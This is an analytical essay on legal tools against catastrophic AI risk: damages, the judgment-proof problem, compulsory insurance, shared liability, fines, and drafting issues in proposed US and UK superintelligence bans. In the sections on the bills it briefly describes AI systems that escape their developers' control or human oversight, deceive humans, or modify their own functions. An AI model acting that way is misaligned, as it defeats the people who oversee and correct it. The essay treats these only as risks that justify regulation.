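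A court could make the injurer pay everyone he exposes to a risk, without waiting for the harm. Cooter considers such a rule efficient and, on one understanding of justice, fair. He prefers awards after the harm mainly because few risks lead to harm, so there are far fewer trials. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no trials at all afterward. Charging for exposure would allow the money to be collected in time, but someone would still have to measure the risk each developer imposes.

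### Whether the risk itself has a price

Cooter's method assumes that people can trade money against a small risk of an incompensable loss. He accepts that the assumption fails when the risk approaches certainty, and says that somebody who imposes such a risk usually deserves punishment. He also accepts that it may fail for some very small risks, such as the risk that a catastrophic war will destroy humanity, which "may not be worth any amount of money". He sets these risks aside because they do not lead to lawsuits. That is reasonable in an article on accident law, but it means he does not defend the method for the worst AI risks.

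Ayal thinks the problem is much more general. Many parents would find it repugnant to name a price for their child's life, and he doubts that they would be comfortable pricing a risk to that life. He grants that they spend limited sums on safety, but he attributes this to an imperfect world in which people must make financial decisions about things that money cannot measure. A parent who spends only $200 on a car seat has not agreed that a stranger may endanger the child for $200.

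This is a good objection to describing the award as fair compensation, but a weaker one to using it as a deterrent, which only has to make skipping the precaution unprofitable. In *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, a survey of the economic arguments, Craswell explains that economists do not need to ask what a human life is worth. They ask which award would have the best consequences, whether or not anyone would call it compensation. But Craswell warns that the best award for one purpose may be wrong for another. Viscusi opposes using such values to set damages because he thinks they would give victims too much insurance. Few parents insure a child's life, for instance, because the death does not increase their need for money.

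Ayal's other main criticism is that people's behavior toward risk is unreliable evidence. Somebody who weighs risks consistently would pay at least as much to remove a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 as to remove a 50 percent chance of losing $2,000, because the average loss is $1,000 in both cases. In experiments, people tend to treat the more probable loss as more real. More people also buy insurance after a well-publicized earthquake, although their own risk has not changed. Since most people err in the same direction, averaging across many people does not remove the error. Cooter anticipates this objection, arguing that courts should follow the reasonable person, who does not make such mistakes, and use average behavior only as evidence. But a court would need a way to tell reasonable behavior from ordinary behavior, and catastrophic AI risk is so unfamiliar that there is little of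 either to study.

Even accurate figures for what people pay to reduce their risk of death may overstate what the reduction is worth to society. Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, describe a rich patient with $4 million, no family and a 40 percent chance of survival. He pays $500,000 for an operation that raises his chance to 50 percent, which implies a value of $5 million for his life. But he spends freely because money is no use to him if he dies, and he is partly buying the chance to enjoy his fortune. Society doesn't lose the fortune when he dies, because somebody else can spend it. If he values life itself, apart from his wealth, at $1 million, the operation is worth only $100,000 to society. Porat and Tabbach conclude that courts should ignore a victim's wealth when they set damages for death. Their correction would reduce the award for an AI disaster that killed a million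 people, but much of it would not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the victims' money.

Pressman (2021), in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, also objects to using the victim's wealth to set awards, and would use the injurer's instead. A court would estimate how much happiness the victim lost and set an award that would reduce the injurer's happiness by the same amount. Since an extra dollar usually matters less to the rich, this would presumably mean larger awards against rich injurers.

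Porat and Tabbach also report an argument by Posner and William Landes, who wrote a book together on the economics of accident law. People demand more money for each extra unit of risk as death becomes more likely, so the right award for a killing that was nearly certain to succeed may be more than the killer owns. Posner and Landes suggest this helps explain why the law punishes such killings with prison. Porat and Tabbach reject the premise that damages should rise with the risk. That premise isn't needed to reach an award too large to pay for an AI catastrophe, because the award in the first row of the table is already $1 trillion at a risk of one in a thousand.

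## What happens to a price that no company can pay

A company that cannot pay the full damages for a harm can still lose everything it owns, and it will spend money to avoid that. The amount it will spend depends on what it owns, not on how much harm it might do. Some people who want to forbid catastrophic AI risk therefore go too far when they argue that a price no company can pay sends no usable signal, and that a developer facing one would behave as if the law charged nothing.

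### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986) uses the term this way in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, though some lawyers use it only for people who own nothing. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

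Suppose an injurer owns assets *A* and has a probability *p* of doing harm *H*. His expected liability is *pH* while *H* is less than *A*. Once *H* exceeds *A*, it is *pA*, however large the harm is. In the second case, he chooses his spending on precautions, *x*, to minimize *x + p(x)A*, although the socially best choice would minimize *x + p(x)H*.

Such an injurer takes too little care and also undertakes activities he should avoid altogether. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. The utility may also spend too little on the plant's safety. Shavell proves that under strict liability an injurer with fewer assets takes less care, and one with few enough assets takes none.

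### A trillion-dollar company

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion by releasing a model that might kill a billion people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 quadrillion. If the developer could pay that much, the release would lose money on average whenever the probability of the disaster exceeded 0.0002 percent, or one in 500,000 ($20 billion divided by $10 quadrillion). But the developer can lose only $1 trillion, so the release looks profitable until the probability reaches 2 percent ($20 billion divided by $1 trillion).

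| People the release might kill | Harm | Highest probability at which the release pays, if the developer could pay in full | Highest probability at which it pays, if the developer can lose only $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 2% | 2% |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1 billion | $10 quadrillion | 0.0002% | 2% |

The price therefore still deters a developer. One that put the probability of a disaster at 5 percent would expect to lose $50 billion and would hold the model back. But the deterrent is 10,000 times too weak for a disaster that kills a billion people, because it stops growing once the number of possible deaths passes 100,000.

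The developer's limited assets also weaken its incentive to take precautions. A test that reduced the probability of the billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 trillion to everyone together but only $1 billion to the developer. An emergency shutdown system that would limit the deaths to 10 million would be worth nothing to the developer, because it would be bankrupt in either case. The developer might even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose one has a 1.5 percent chance of killing 100,000 people and the other has a 1 percent chance of killing a billion. The developer's expected liability is $15 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second, so it would choose the second, even though the expected death toll is 10 million, compared with 1,500 for the first.

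An ordinary price would work for an AI accident as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but not for one as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The developer in the example could pay eight times the damage from Katrina, but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic.

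### Why the signal may be weaker still

The calculation treats the developer as a single owner who stands to lose $1 trillion. Shareholders of a real company have limited liability, so they can lose their shares but not their other property. A company can get the same protection by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary. If a subsidiary owned $10 billion and passed its profits to its parent, a release that earned $20 billion would be profitable for the parent even if disaster were certain. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Shavell lists this among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem and notes that it works to the extent that the parent has assets of its own and can control what the subsidiary does.

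Managers may have less to lose than shareholders. Companies often pay them partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Suppose an executive's only stake is an option to buy 0.1 percent of the company at its present value of $1 trillion, and a release is equally likely to add $100 billion to that value or to destroy the company. On average, the shareholders would lose $450 billion, but the executive would gain $50 million, because she makes $100 million if the release succeeds and doesn't use the option if it fails. An executive who received options years ago, when the shares were much cheaper, has more to lose and would be more careful.

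The signal also depends on the developer's own estimate of the probability of disaster. A developer that puts it at 0.01 percent expects to lose $100 million, even if better-informed people put it at 5 percent. In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that liability alone would do little to restrain a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, and gives the example of Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta.

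Liability adds nothing to a developer's fear of human extinction, because no court would be left and the owners would lose everything anyway.

### What makes the signal stronger

Developers would die in an extinction too, and bankruptcy law can't protect them from that. Weil agrees that this gives them a reason to be careful but thinks it is much too weak. He imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $80 billion, which is more than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. Yet an executive who valued her own life at $1 billion would value the risk to herself at only $1,000. If the chance of extinction were 2 percent, she would value that risk at $20 million, which might be more than she stood to earn from the release. Fear of death can therefore restrain developers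 who believe the risk is high, but it does little to stop them from taking small risks with very large numbers of lives.

Negligence rules give a company that could not pay for the harm it might cause more reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes a ruinous judgment less likely, but under negligence, a company that takes due care escapes liability entirely. Suppose that spending $1 billion on extra testing would reduce the trillion-dollar developer's risk of catastrophe from 0.15 percent to 0.1 percent. Under strict liability, the testing would cut its expected liability by only $500 million, so it would skip the testing. Under negligence, if due care required the testing, doing it would eliminate the whole $1.5 billion of expected liability, so the developer would test. Shavell proves that under negligence, some injurers who could not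 pay for the full harm still take proper care.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* challenges this result. Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as driving slowly, which leaves the injurer's assets untouched. The paper finds that if care costs money, a judgment-proof injurer takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. Care is then partly free to the injurer, because the money spent on it would otherwise have gone to the victims if an accident happened. A footnote in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) adds that this effect matters less when accidents are less likely. In the testing example it is worth about $1 million, far too little to change the decision.

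Negligence has a different weakness. A company that takes due care pays nothing, so it has no reason to ask whether it should release the model at all.

### Compulsory insurance

Governments often make people buy insurance before they do something dangerous, as most American states require of drivers. In his 2005 article, Shavell considers a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the person pays a premium of $5,000 and may decide the activity isn't worth it.

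In principle, full insurance would remove the judgment-proof problem, because a developer that could not pay for the harm could still pay the premium. A fair premium is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a developer with a one-in-500,000 chance of killing a billion people would pay $20 billion. That is what it expects to earn, so it would give up any riskier release.

The law has to make insurance compulsory because people who could not pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy full cover. If the man with $30,000 insured himself against the $100,000 liability, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Companies can meet the requirement more easily than individuals because they can borrow against their expected profits, while some drivers could not afford a fair premium even though they benefit greatly from driving.

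Whether insurance also makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check precautions, it can charge less for a smaller risk. In Shavell's example, insurance then raises the reward for reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point from $100 to $500. If the insurer cannot check precautions, insurance may make an accident more likely. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. It might skip extra safety inspections that do not affect its premium, although it would have paid for them if its own $200 million had been at risk. Insurers often test AI models on simulated tasks before covering them, which gives them some view of a developer's care. But these tests mainly measure how often a model makes mistakes, which may be a poor guide to whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

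The larger difficulty is that nobody sells enough insurance. In October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re offered cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. At $10 million a life, that would pay for five deaths. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

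Anthropic warned investors of the same problem when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its registration statement, in which the company acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in these documents, so the warning is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal would be. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing also disclosed an actual shortfall. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was far smaller than the cost of any catastrophe.

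Insurers are also starto exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* reports that these can remove cover for injury and property damage. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* described insurers as still undecided and suggested that customers might influence them at renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has since said that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on excluding AI.

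Insurance against cyberattacks developed similarly. Insurers first excluded the risk from general policies and later sold separate policies for it. Cover for ordinary AI accidents will probably grow too, but cover for a billion deaths will not, because an insurer that promised $10 quadrillion would itself be judgment-proof and would have no reason to charge for losses it could never pay.

Insurance on a realistic scale would restrain small developers more than large ones. Suppose the law required a $100 billion policy, ten times the ceiling Weil gave in 2024, and an insurer sold one. A startup worth $10 billion would then have $110 billion at stake, eleven times as much as before. The trillion-dollar developer would have $1.1 trillion at stake, and its release would be profitable up to a 1.8 percent probability of harm instead of 2 percent.

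Weil's best argument for compulsory insurance is that it brings in an insurer, who loses money by underestimating the risk and does not share the profits from the release. This argument applies whatever the size of the policy. A developer who dismissed the danger would have to convince the insurer, which partly solves the problem of disputed probabilities. Insurers might also restrain managers directly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to protect executives from personal liability if someone had reported a safety problem internally.

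Weil would let regulators decide how much insurance each model needs, based on the worst harm it could do. If no insurer could provide that much, the requirement would in effect ban the model. The ban would be crude because it would ignore probability, stopping a release with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe as well as one with a one-in-ten chance. Shavell makes a similar criticism of laws that require a minimum level of assets. A chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but have expected losses of only about $100,000. A law requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who had less but were willing to pay the $100,000.

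Governments could also insure what private companies will not. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, which requires US nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, and limits their liability beyond that. A backstop would help compensate victims and might persuade insurers to cover smaller losses. It would not make developers more careful unless the government charged them for it, which would require the government to estimate the risk.

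### Sharing the bill across the industry

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He bases this on American state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials would estimate from measures such as its AI revenue and the computing power it used.

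Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion. Victims could then collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The developer planning the $20 billion release could still lose only its own $1 trillion, so the release would still look profitable to it if the probability of harm were below 2 percent. But its rivals would now have a reason to stop it, because at a probability of 1 percent the release would cost the other four $40 billion in expected liability, twice what it would earn. They could offer to pay the developer to delay, or press it to accept outside audits. If they could bargain easily, the five together would abandon the release at any risk above 0.4 percent.

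Friedman also hopes that shared liability would lead developers to share safety tools. A company that invents a better way to detect dangerous behavior in a model has little to gain by selling it, because others can copy it. But the company would benefit when its rivals used the tool, since it would pay part of the cost if their models caused a disaster. Shared liability might also slow the race between developers. Currently, a developer that delays a model to make it safer loses ground to rivals that don't. Developers would have more reason to accept a joint delay if each had to pay for the others' mistakes.

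This bargaining would be difficult in practice. Developers guard their methods as trade secrets, so they might not know how dangerous a rival's model was. Competitors who agree to delay their products can also look like a cartel, though Friedman suggests the law could exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules. Foreign developers outside the scheme could continue as before.

Another worry is that a developer might become careless if others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that the others should normally pay only after the developer has used up its own assets, so the developer would have as much to lose as before. But he doubts that bankrupting the developer first is always wise, because it might have been close to an important safety discovery, and a less scrupulous company might buy what remained of it. He also acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers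 liable, so it would work better alongside the strict liability bills that some legislators have proposed.

Even a shared-liability scheme that worked perfectly would only raise the limit on what can be paid. The five developers' combined $5 trillion would cover less than a third of the damage the coronavirus did to the United States, and it would be 2,000 times too small to cover a billion deaths. Shared liability is therefore most useful for disasters that would bankrupt one company but not the whole industry.

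### Collecting the money before a catastrophe

Bankruptcy weakens a price only if payment comes after the harm. If a government charged developers for expected harm before each release, a developer that could not pay could not release its model. Weil favors this kind of charge for carbon dioxide, because every ton does the same damage and officials can count the tons. He rejects it for AI because two models of the same size may not be equally dangerous, and nobody can yet measure the difference in advance. A court would know more after an accident, when it could examine how the model failed.

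*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes collecting the money through accidents that companies can pay for. If a model did modest harm in a way that could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. In the interview, Weil imagines a model that has a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $81 billion. If every such release led to one small accident, an $81 billion award would be enough. If only one release in 100 did, the award would have to be $8.1 trillion, which no company could pay. The method therefore does little about dangers that give no warning. It would also require American courts to award punitive damages even when the company had not acted with malice or recklessness.

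Another approach is an act-based penalty, which fines dangerous conduct whether or not harm follows. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed combining fines with compulsory insurance and bounties. Under his proposal, anyone who proves that a person broke the law collects a bounty, and the offender's insurer pays the fine. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* adapts the idea to research that might cause human extinction.

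The size of the harm no longer determines how large the penalty must be. To deter a forbidden release that would earn $20 billion, the expected fine must exceed $20 billion. If the chance of conviction is one in two, a fine just above $40 billion is enough, and a trillion-dollar company could pay that. The necessary fine exceeds the company's worth only if the chance of conviction is below 2 percent. Bounties help keep that chance high, because an engineer who could collect even a small part of $40 billion has a strong reason to report a violation.

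Fines of this kind are sanctions, so a legislature must first decide which acts to forbid. That gives up the main advantage Weil claims for liability over regulation. Bounties could also encourage false accusations, and an offender whose insurer pays the fine has less reason to obey. Shavell notes that people cannot insure against criminal fines and certain civil penalties, and that forbidding insurance can make them more careful. Hanson's proposal therefore needs insurers that watch their clients closely and refuse to cover the dangerous ones.

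A $40 billion fine might deter a large company, but no engineer could pay it. Extinction Bounties expresses doubt about requiring everyone to insure against such fines, since hardly anybody will ever come close to breaking the rules, and finds no decisive argument for or against requiring software engineers to do so. Under its proposal, a convicted person who could not pay would lose what he owned and then go to prison, perhaps with the option of working there to pay off the rest. In Hanson's original scheme, which would cover all crimes, the only offence that leads to prison is being uninsured.

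## Writing a prohibition on catastrophic risk

Nobody could collect a fine or run a prison after human extinction. Replacing damages with prison therefore does nothing about the worst risk if people can be punished only after the harm occurs. A criminal law against extinction has to specify and forbid conduct that comes before it.

### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

Steven Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) compares three stages at which the law can intervene. A preventive rule stops an act before anyone commits it, as when a licensing office refuses to let an unqualified pilot fly. An act-based penalty, such as the one for drunk driving, applies once someone commits the act, whether or not it causes harm. A harm-based penalty applies only if the harm occurs, as damages do after an accident.

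Harm-based penalties take little work to administer, because most risky acts end harmlessly and officials can ignore them. Officials also don't have to work out in advance which acts are dangerous, an advantage Weil claims for liability. But a penalty that rarely applies must be very large to deter anyone. The case for act-based penalties is therefore strongest when the harm is so unlikely, or so great, that no injurer could bear a large enough penalty.

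Suppose a chief executive would personally gain $50 million by releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills many people but leaves the courts working. If the law punishes her only after a catastrophe, the punishment must be as bad for her as losing $5 billion ($50 million divided by 0.01) to deter her. If it punishes the release itself, and officials detect half of all such releases, a punishment as bad as losing $100 million is enough.

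Punishments also have a ceiling. Suppose she thinks life in prison would be as bad as losing $500 million.

| When the law imposes life in prison | Chance that she suffers it | Expected penalty | Her gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a catastrophe | 1% | $5 million | $50 million |
| After the release, if officials detect it | 50% | $250 million | $50 million |

The threat of life in prison after a catastrophe would not stop her, but the same threat for the release would. Whether the law punishes the release or the catastrophe matters more here than whether the penalty is prison or a fine. If she could pay it, the expected penalty from even a $100 million fine for the release would be ten times that of a life sentence for the catastrophe.

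An act-based penalty also deters people who deny the danger. If the executive puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, a harm-based punishment would have to be as bad for her as losing $500 billion. The penalty for the release itself could stay at $100 million, because the amount needed depends on her chance of getting caught and not on what she believes about AI.

The drawback is that the law also punishes people who do no harm. Ninety-nine of every 100 releases like hers would end without a catastrophe, and the executives responsible for them would be just as guilty as the one whose release caused it. Punishing them is defensible if the release was a terrible gamble, but the drafter has to identify such gambles in advance.

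Neither kind of penalty deters someone who expects to escape punishment, perhaps because she thinks the model will make her company too powerful to prosecute. Only a preventive rule can stop her, such as a power to cut off her access to the computers she needs. But preventive rules usually need to be backed by an act-based penalty for anyone who goes ahead without permission.

### Two bills

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed prohibitions of this kind in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted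 the British bill.

Both bills combine prevention with punishment. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the American bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before deploying it publicly. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted for Parliament, the home secretary could order a developer to suspend an activity, and could issue a renewable emergency direction of up to six months even if the developer had broken no rule.

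Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as still in committee. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass because Parliament gives them little time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. For now the bills matter mainly as attempts to solve a drafting problem.

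### What to forbid

A law could forbid causing a catastrophe, much as the law of manslaughter forbids causing a death. Jurors could see whether the harm had happened, and nobody would go to prison for a release that turned out to be safe. But the law would have all the weaknesses of other harm-based penalties.

Another option is to forbid creating a serious risk of catastrophe. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, contains a general offence of recklessly endangering another person. If a man fires a rifle near a playground, jurors can judge the danger from experience, but they have no experience of a new AI model and would depend on experts. Suppose the law forbids releasing any model with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The prosecution's expert puts the chance at one in 100, and the defense's expert puts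 it at one in 100,000. If the jurors find both estimates reasonable, they must acquit, because guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. As long as experts disagree this much, prosecutors would convict hardly anyone of an offence defined only by risk.

A law can forbid a kind of system whatever its owner wants it for. Enforcing it requires showing what the system can do, which testing can partly establish, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. A law can also forbid breaching a safety duty, such as by training a model without a required security measure. This is the easiest offence to prove, and it fits Cooter's information rule because officials can often judge a precaution more easily than the harm. But a developer might obey every rule and still build something catastrophic that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

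American weapons law gives drafters two models. The main biological weapons offence, section 175 of Title 18 of the United States Code, depends on purpose. It forbids anyone to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, but exempts protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. The smallpox offence, section 175c, applies whatever the purpose. It forbids anyone to knowingly make or possess the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Atomic Energy Act similarly lets only the government and those working for it develop atomic weapons.

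Frontier AI fits the smallpox model better. Nearly all developers want to sell useful products or advance science, so a law that exempted peaceful purposes would exempt nearly all of them. A model that escapes its developer's control is just as dangerous if the developer meant well. ControlAI's draft therefore rules out the defence that a developer's activities "were intended to produce benefits of any kind".

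Sobel himself points out a limit to the comparison with weapons in an article for PoliticsHome. He argues that nobody could possess and wield a superintelligence, because it would itself be a threat, even to the country that built it. While a weapons law mostly restrains people who want the weapon, a law against superintelligence would have to restrain people who expect to control what they build and would stop voluntarily if they agreed with Sobel.

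### Where to draw the line

The smallpox offence is defined unusually precisely. It covers any derivative of the main form of the virus that shares more than 85 percent of the gene sequence of smallpox, so a laboratory can sequence a virus to find out whether the offence covers it. Nobody has a similar measurement for superintelligence, and drafters have tried several definitions.

The American sponsors, Sanders and Casar, began with a broad definition of artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued with their first announcement on 3 September, covered any system able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*,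 narrowed the definition to an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not mention human intelligence. Applying each definition to the same hypothetical systems shows how the definitions differ.

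| System | American summary, 3 September | American release, 23 September | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals people at most intellectual work but does not surpass them, and could not threaten a government | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Surpasses people at most intellectual work but could not threaten a government | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Does nothing except hack, but could disable a country's police and army | Arguable | Probably not covered | Covered |

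The American definitions mainly concern how intelligent a system is, while ControlAI's concerns what it could do to a state. Intelligence is only a rough guide to danger, so ControlAI's definition addresses the harm more directly. It is also harder to test, because a developer cannot safely find out whether a model could defeat the British army. Under the American definitions, a developer can compare a model's exam results with people's, but would still have to guess whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist.

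Even ControlAI has not settled on one definition of superintelligence. The *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which the group also worked on with Sobel, defines it as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A hacking system that could cripple the police only when a hostile government directed it would meet the draft bill's definition, which does not require the system to act on its own, but not the amendment's.

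Both bills therefore also restrict warning signs that officials could detect earlier. The American bill bans systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Taken literally, some of these are common. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, so the clause would have to exclude harmless deception.

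ControlAI's draft divides its warning signs into three groups. The home secretary would monitor the supply of computing power by requiring designated providers to record who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take official precautions against improving a model's skill at hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, or creating dangerous technology. The draft would ban automated AI research, with the same penalties as for developing a superintelligence.

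The ban on automated research has the most workable boundary in either bill. An AI system violates the ban if it helps set the aims or methods of AI research without a person's approval before each important stage. A company could keep records of those approvals, and an inspector could check them. The ban would still need interpretation, because an engineer who approves 200 pages of a model's plans in a minute has technically approved them.

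### How much the accused must have known

The weapons offences generally apply only to people who act knowingly. That is reasonable for smallpox, which people are unlikely to make by accident. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a law that required them to know in advance would miss the most likely route to disaster. At the other extreme, the law could imprison anyone who developed a forbidden system, however careful they had been. This would be hard to justify for people who could not have foreseen the result, and it might deter useful work on systems that were far from being forbidden.

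Both bills require at least recklessness for liability. Tom's Guide reports that the American bill would apply its prison terms to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals unconnected with a company, who recklessly violate it. ControlAI's draft covers people who intentionally work to develop a superintelligence and people who act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing one.

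ControlAI's definition of recklessness is broader than the usual one, which requires the accused to know of the risk. It covers anyone who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have done so. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore be guilty. That is closer to negligence, which is a low standard of fault for an offence that can carry a life sentence.

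The draft also requires courts to presume that there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence if a developer's work has materially improved one of the four dangerous skills. If the developer also ignored an official precaution materially connected with that risk, doing so is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and the model is much better at hacking than the company's previous one. The company had broken a rule requiring it to filter hacking manuals out of the training data. Prosecutors could prove the improvement with test results and the lapse with the company's own records. They would not have to show that the model was close to being able to defeat the police or the army. The company would then have to produce evidence that it had behaved reasonably, and the court would consider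 whether it had taken other precautions or ignored warnings.

With these presumptions, a jury does not have to choose between experts who put the risk at one in 100 and at one in 100,000, because the legislature has decided in advance which facts count as a serious risk. In practice, the offence of creating a risk becomes an offence of breaching a safety duty. The danger is that the punishment may still be the one designed for creating a risk. A company that carelessly skipped one filter could be guilty of the same crime as a company that raced toward superintelligence while ignoring its own tests, and the law would distinguish them only at sentencing.

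A further clause makes individuals guilty of another person's offence if they are partly responsible for it or take part in activities that contribute to it. An accused engineer can avoid conviction by showing that she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. She must show all three, so an engineer who suspected something and complained to her manager might still be guilty. The draft does require the government to create immunity for whistleblowers who act in good faith. The American approach of concentrating on decision-makers seems fairer and would probably deter almost as well, since they can cancel a release.

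Criminal drafting also has to be exact, and errors are easy to miss. Clause 13(9) of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence for a developer to ignore official precautions, but the clause that sets the fine refers to an offence under clause 13(7), which is about the home secretary's duty to review her own assessments. Read literally, the draft sets no fine for the developer's offence. The mistake is easy to correct before the draft becomes law, but a defense lawyer could use it afterward.

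### The objection that nobody could know what is forbidden

American courts can strike down a criminal statute for being vague. People should be able to tell in advance whether an act is a crime, and a vague law also lets prosecutors choose whom to pursue. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. But the Court did not doubt that a law can apply a standard of substantial risk to a person's actual conduct.

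That distinction helps a ban on superintelligence when a company has already trained a model, because a court can examine what that model does. If the company stopped halfway, the distinction hurts the ban, because the court must imagine what the finished model would have done, which is closer to the guesswork that the Court rejected.

Vagueness also changes how a sanction works. A clear line makes an offender's expected cost jump suddenly, as the fuel depot's did, while a blurred line makes it rise gradually, as a price does. Suppose a developer plans a lawful project worth $30 million. If there is a 40 percent chance that a court would wrongly call it forbidden, and the punishment would cost the developer $100 million, the expected penalty is $40 million. The developer abandons the project, but would go ahead with a similar one worth $50 million. A vague ban with a severe punishment therefore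 works like a price on conduct near the line, including conduct that is lawful.

Some supporters of a ban would welcome this, because they can reasonably want developers to keep well away from the line if crossing it means extinction. But prosecutors will charge whatever looks dangerous to them, which is not necessarily what is dangerous, and the threat of prosecution may most frighten small firms that cannot afford lawyers.

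Advance approval is a better answer, because a developer that can ask an agency whether a project is lawful, and rely on the reply, doesn't have to guess. The American bill's system of plans and approvals could provide such rulings. ControlAI's draft lets the home secretary publish tests and thresholds for dangerous skills, but a court would treat the results only as evidence, so a developer that passed every test could still face prosecution. A legislature could limit the vague offence to developers that never asked for approval or lied to get it, so that others would not face its uncertainty.

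### The objection that the ban would catch useful research

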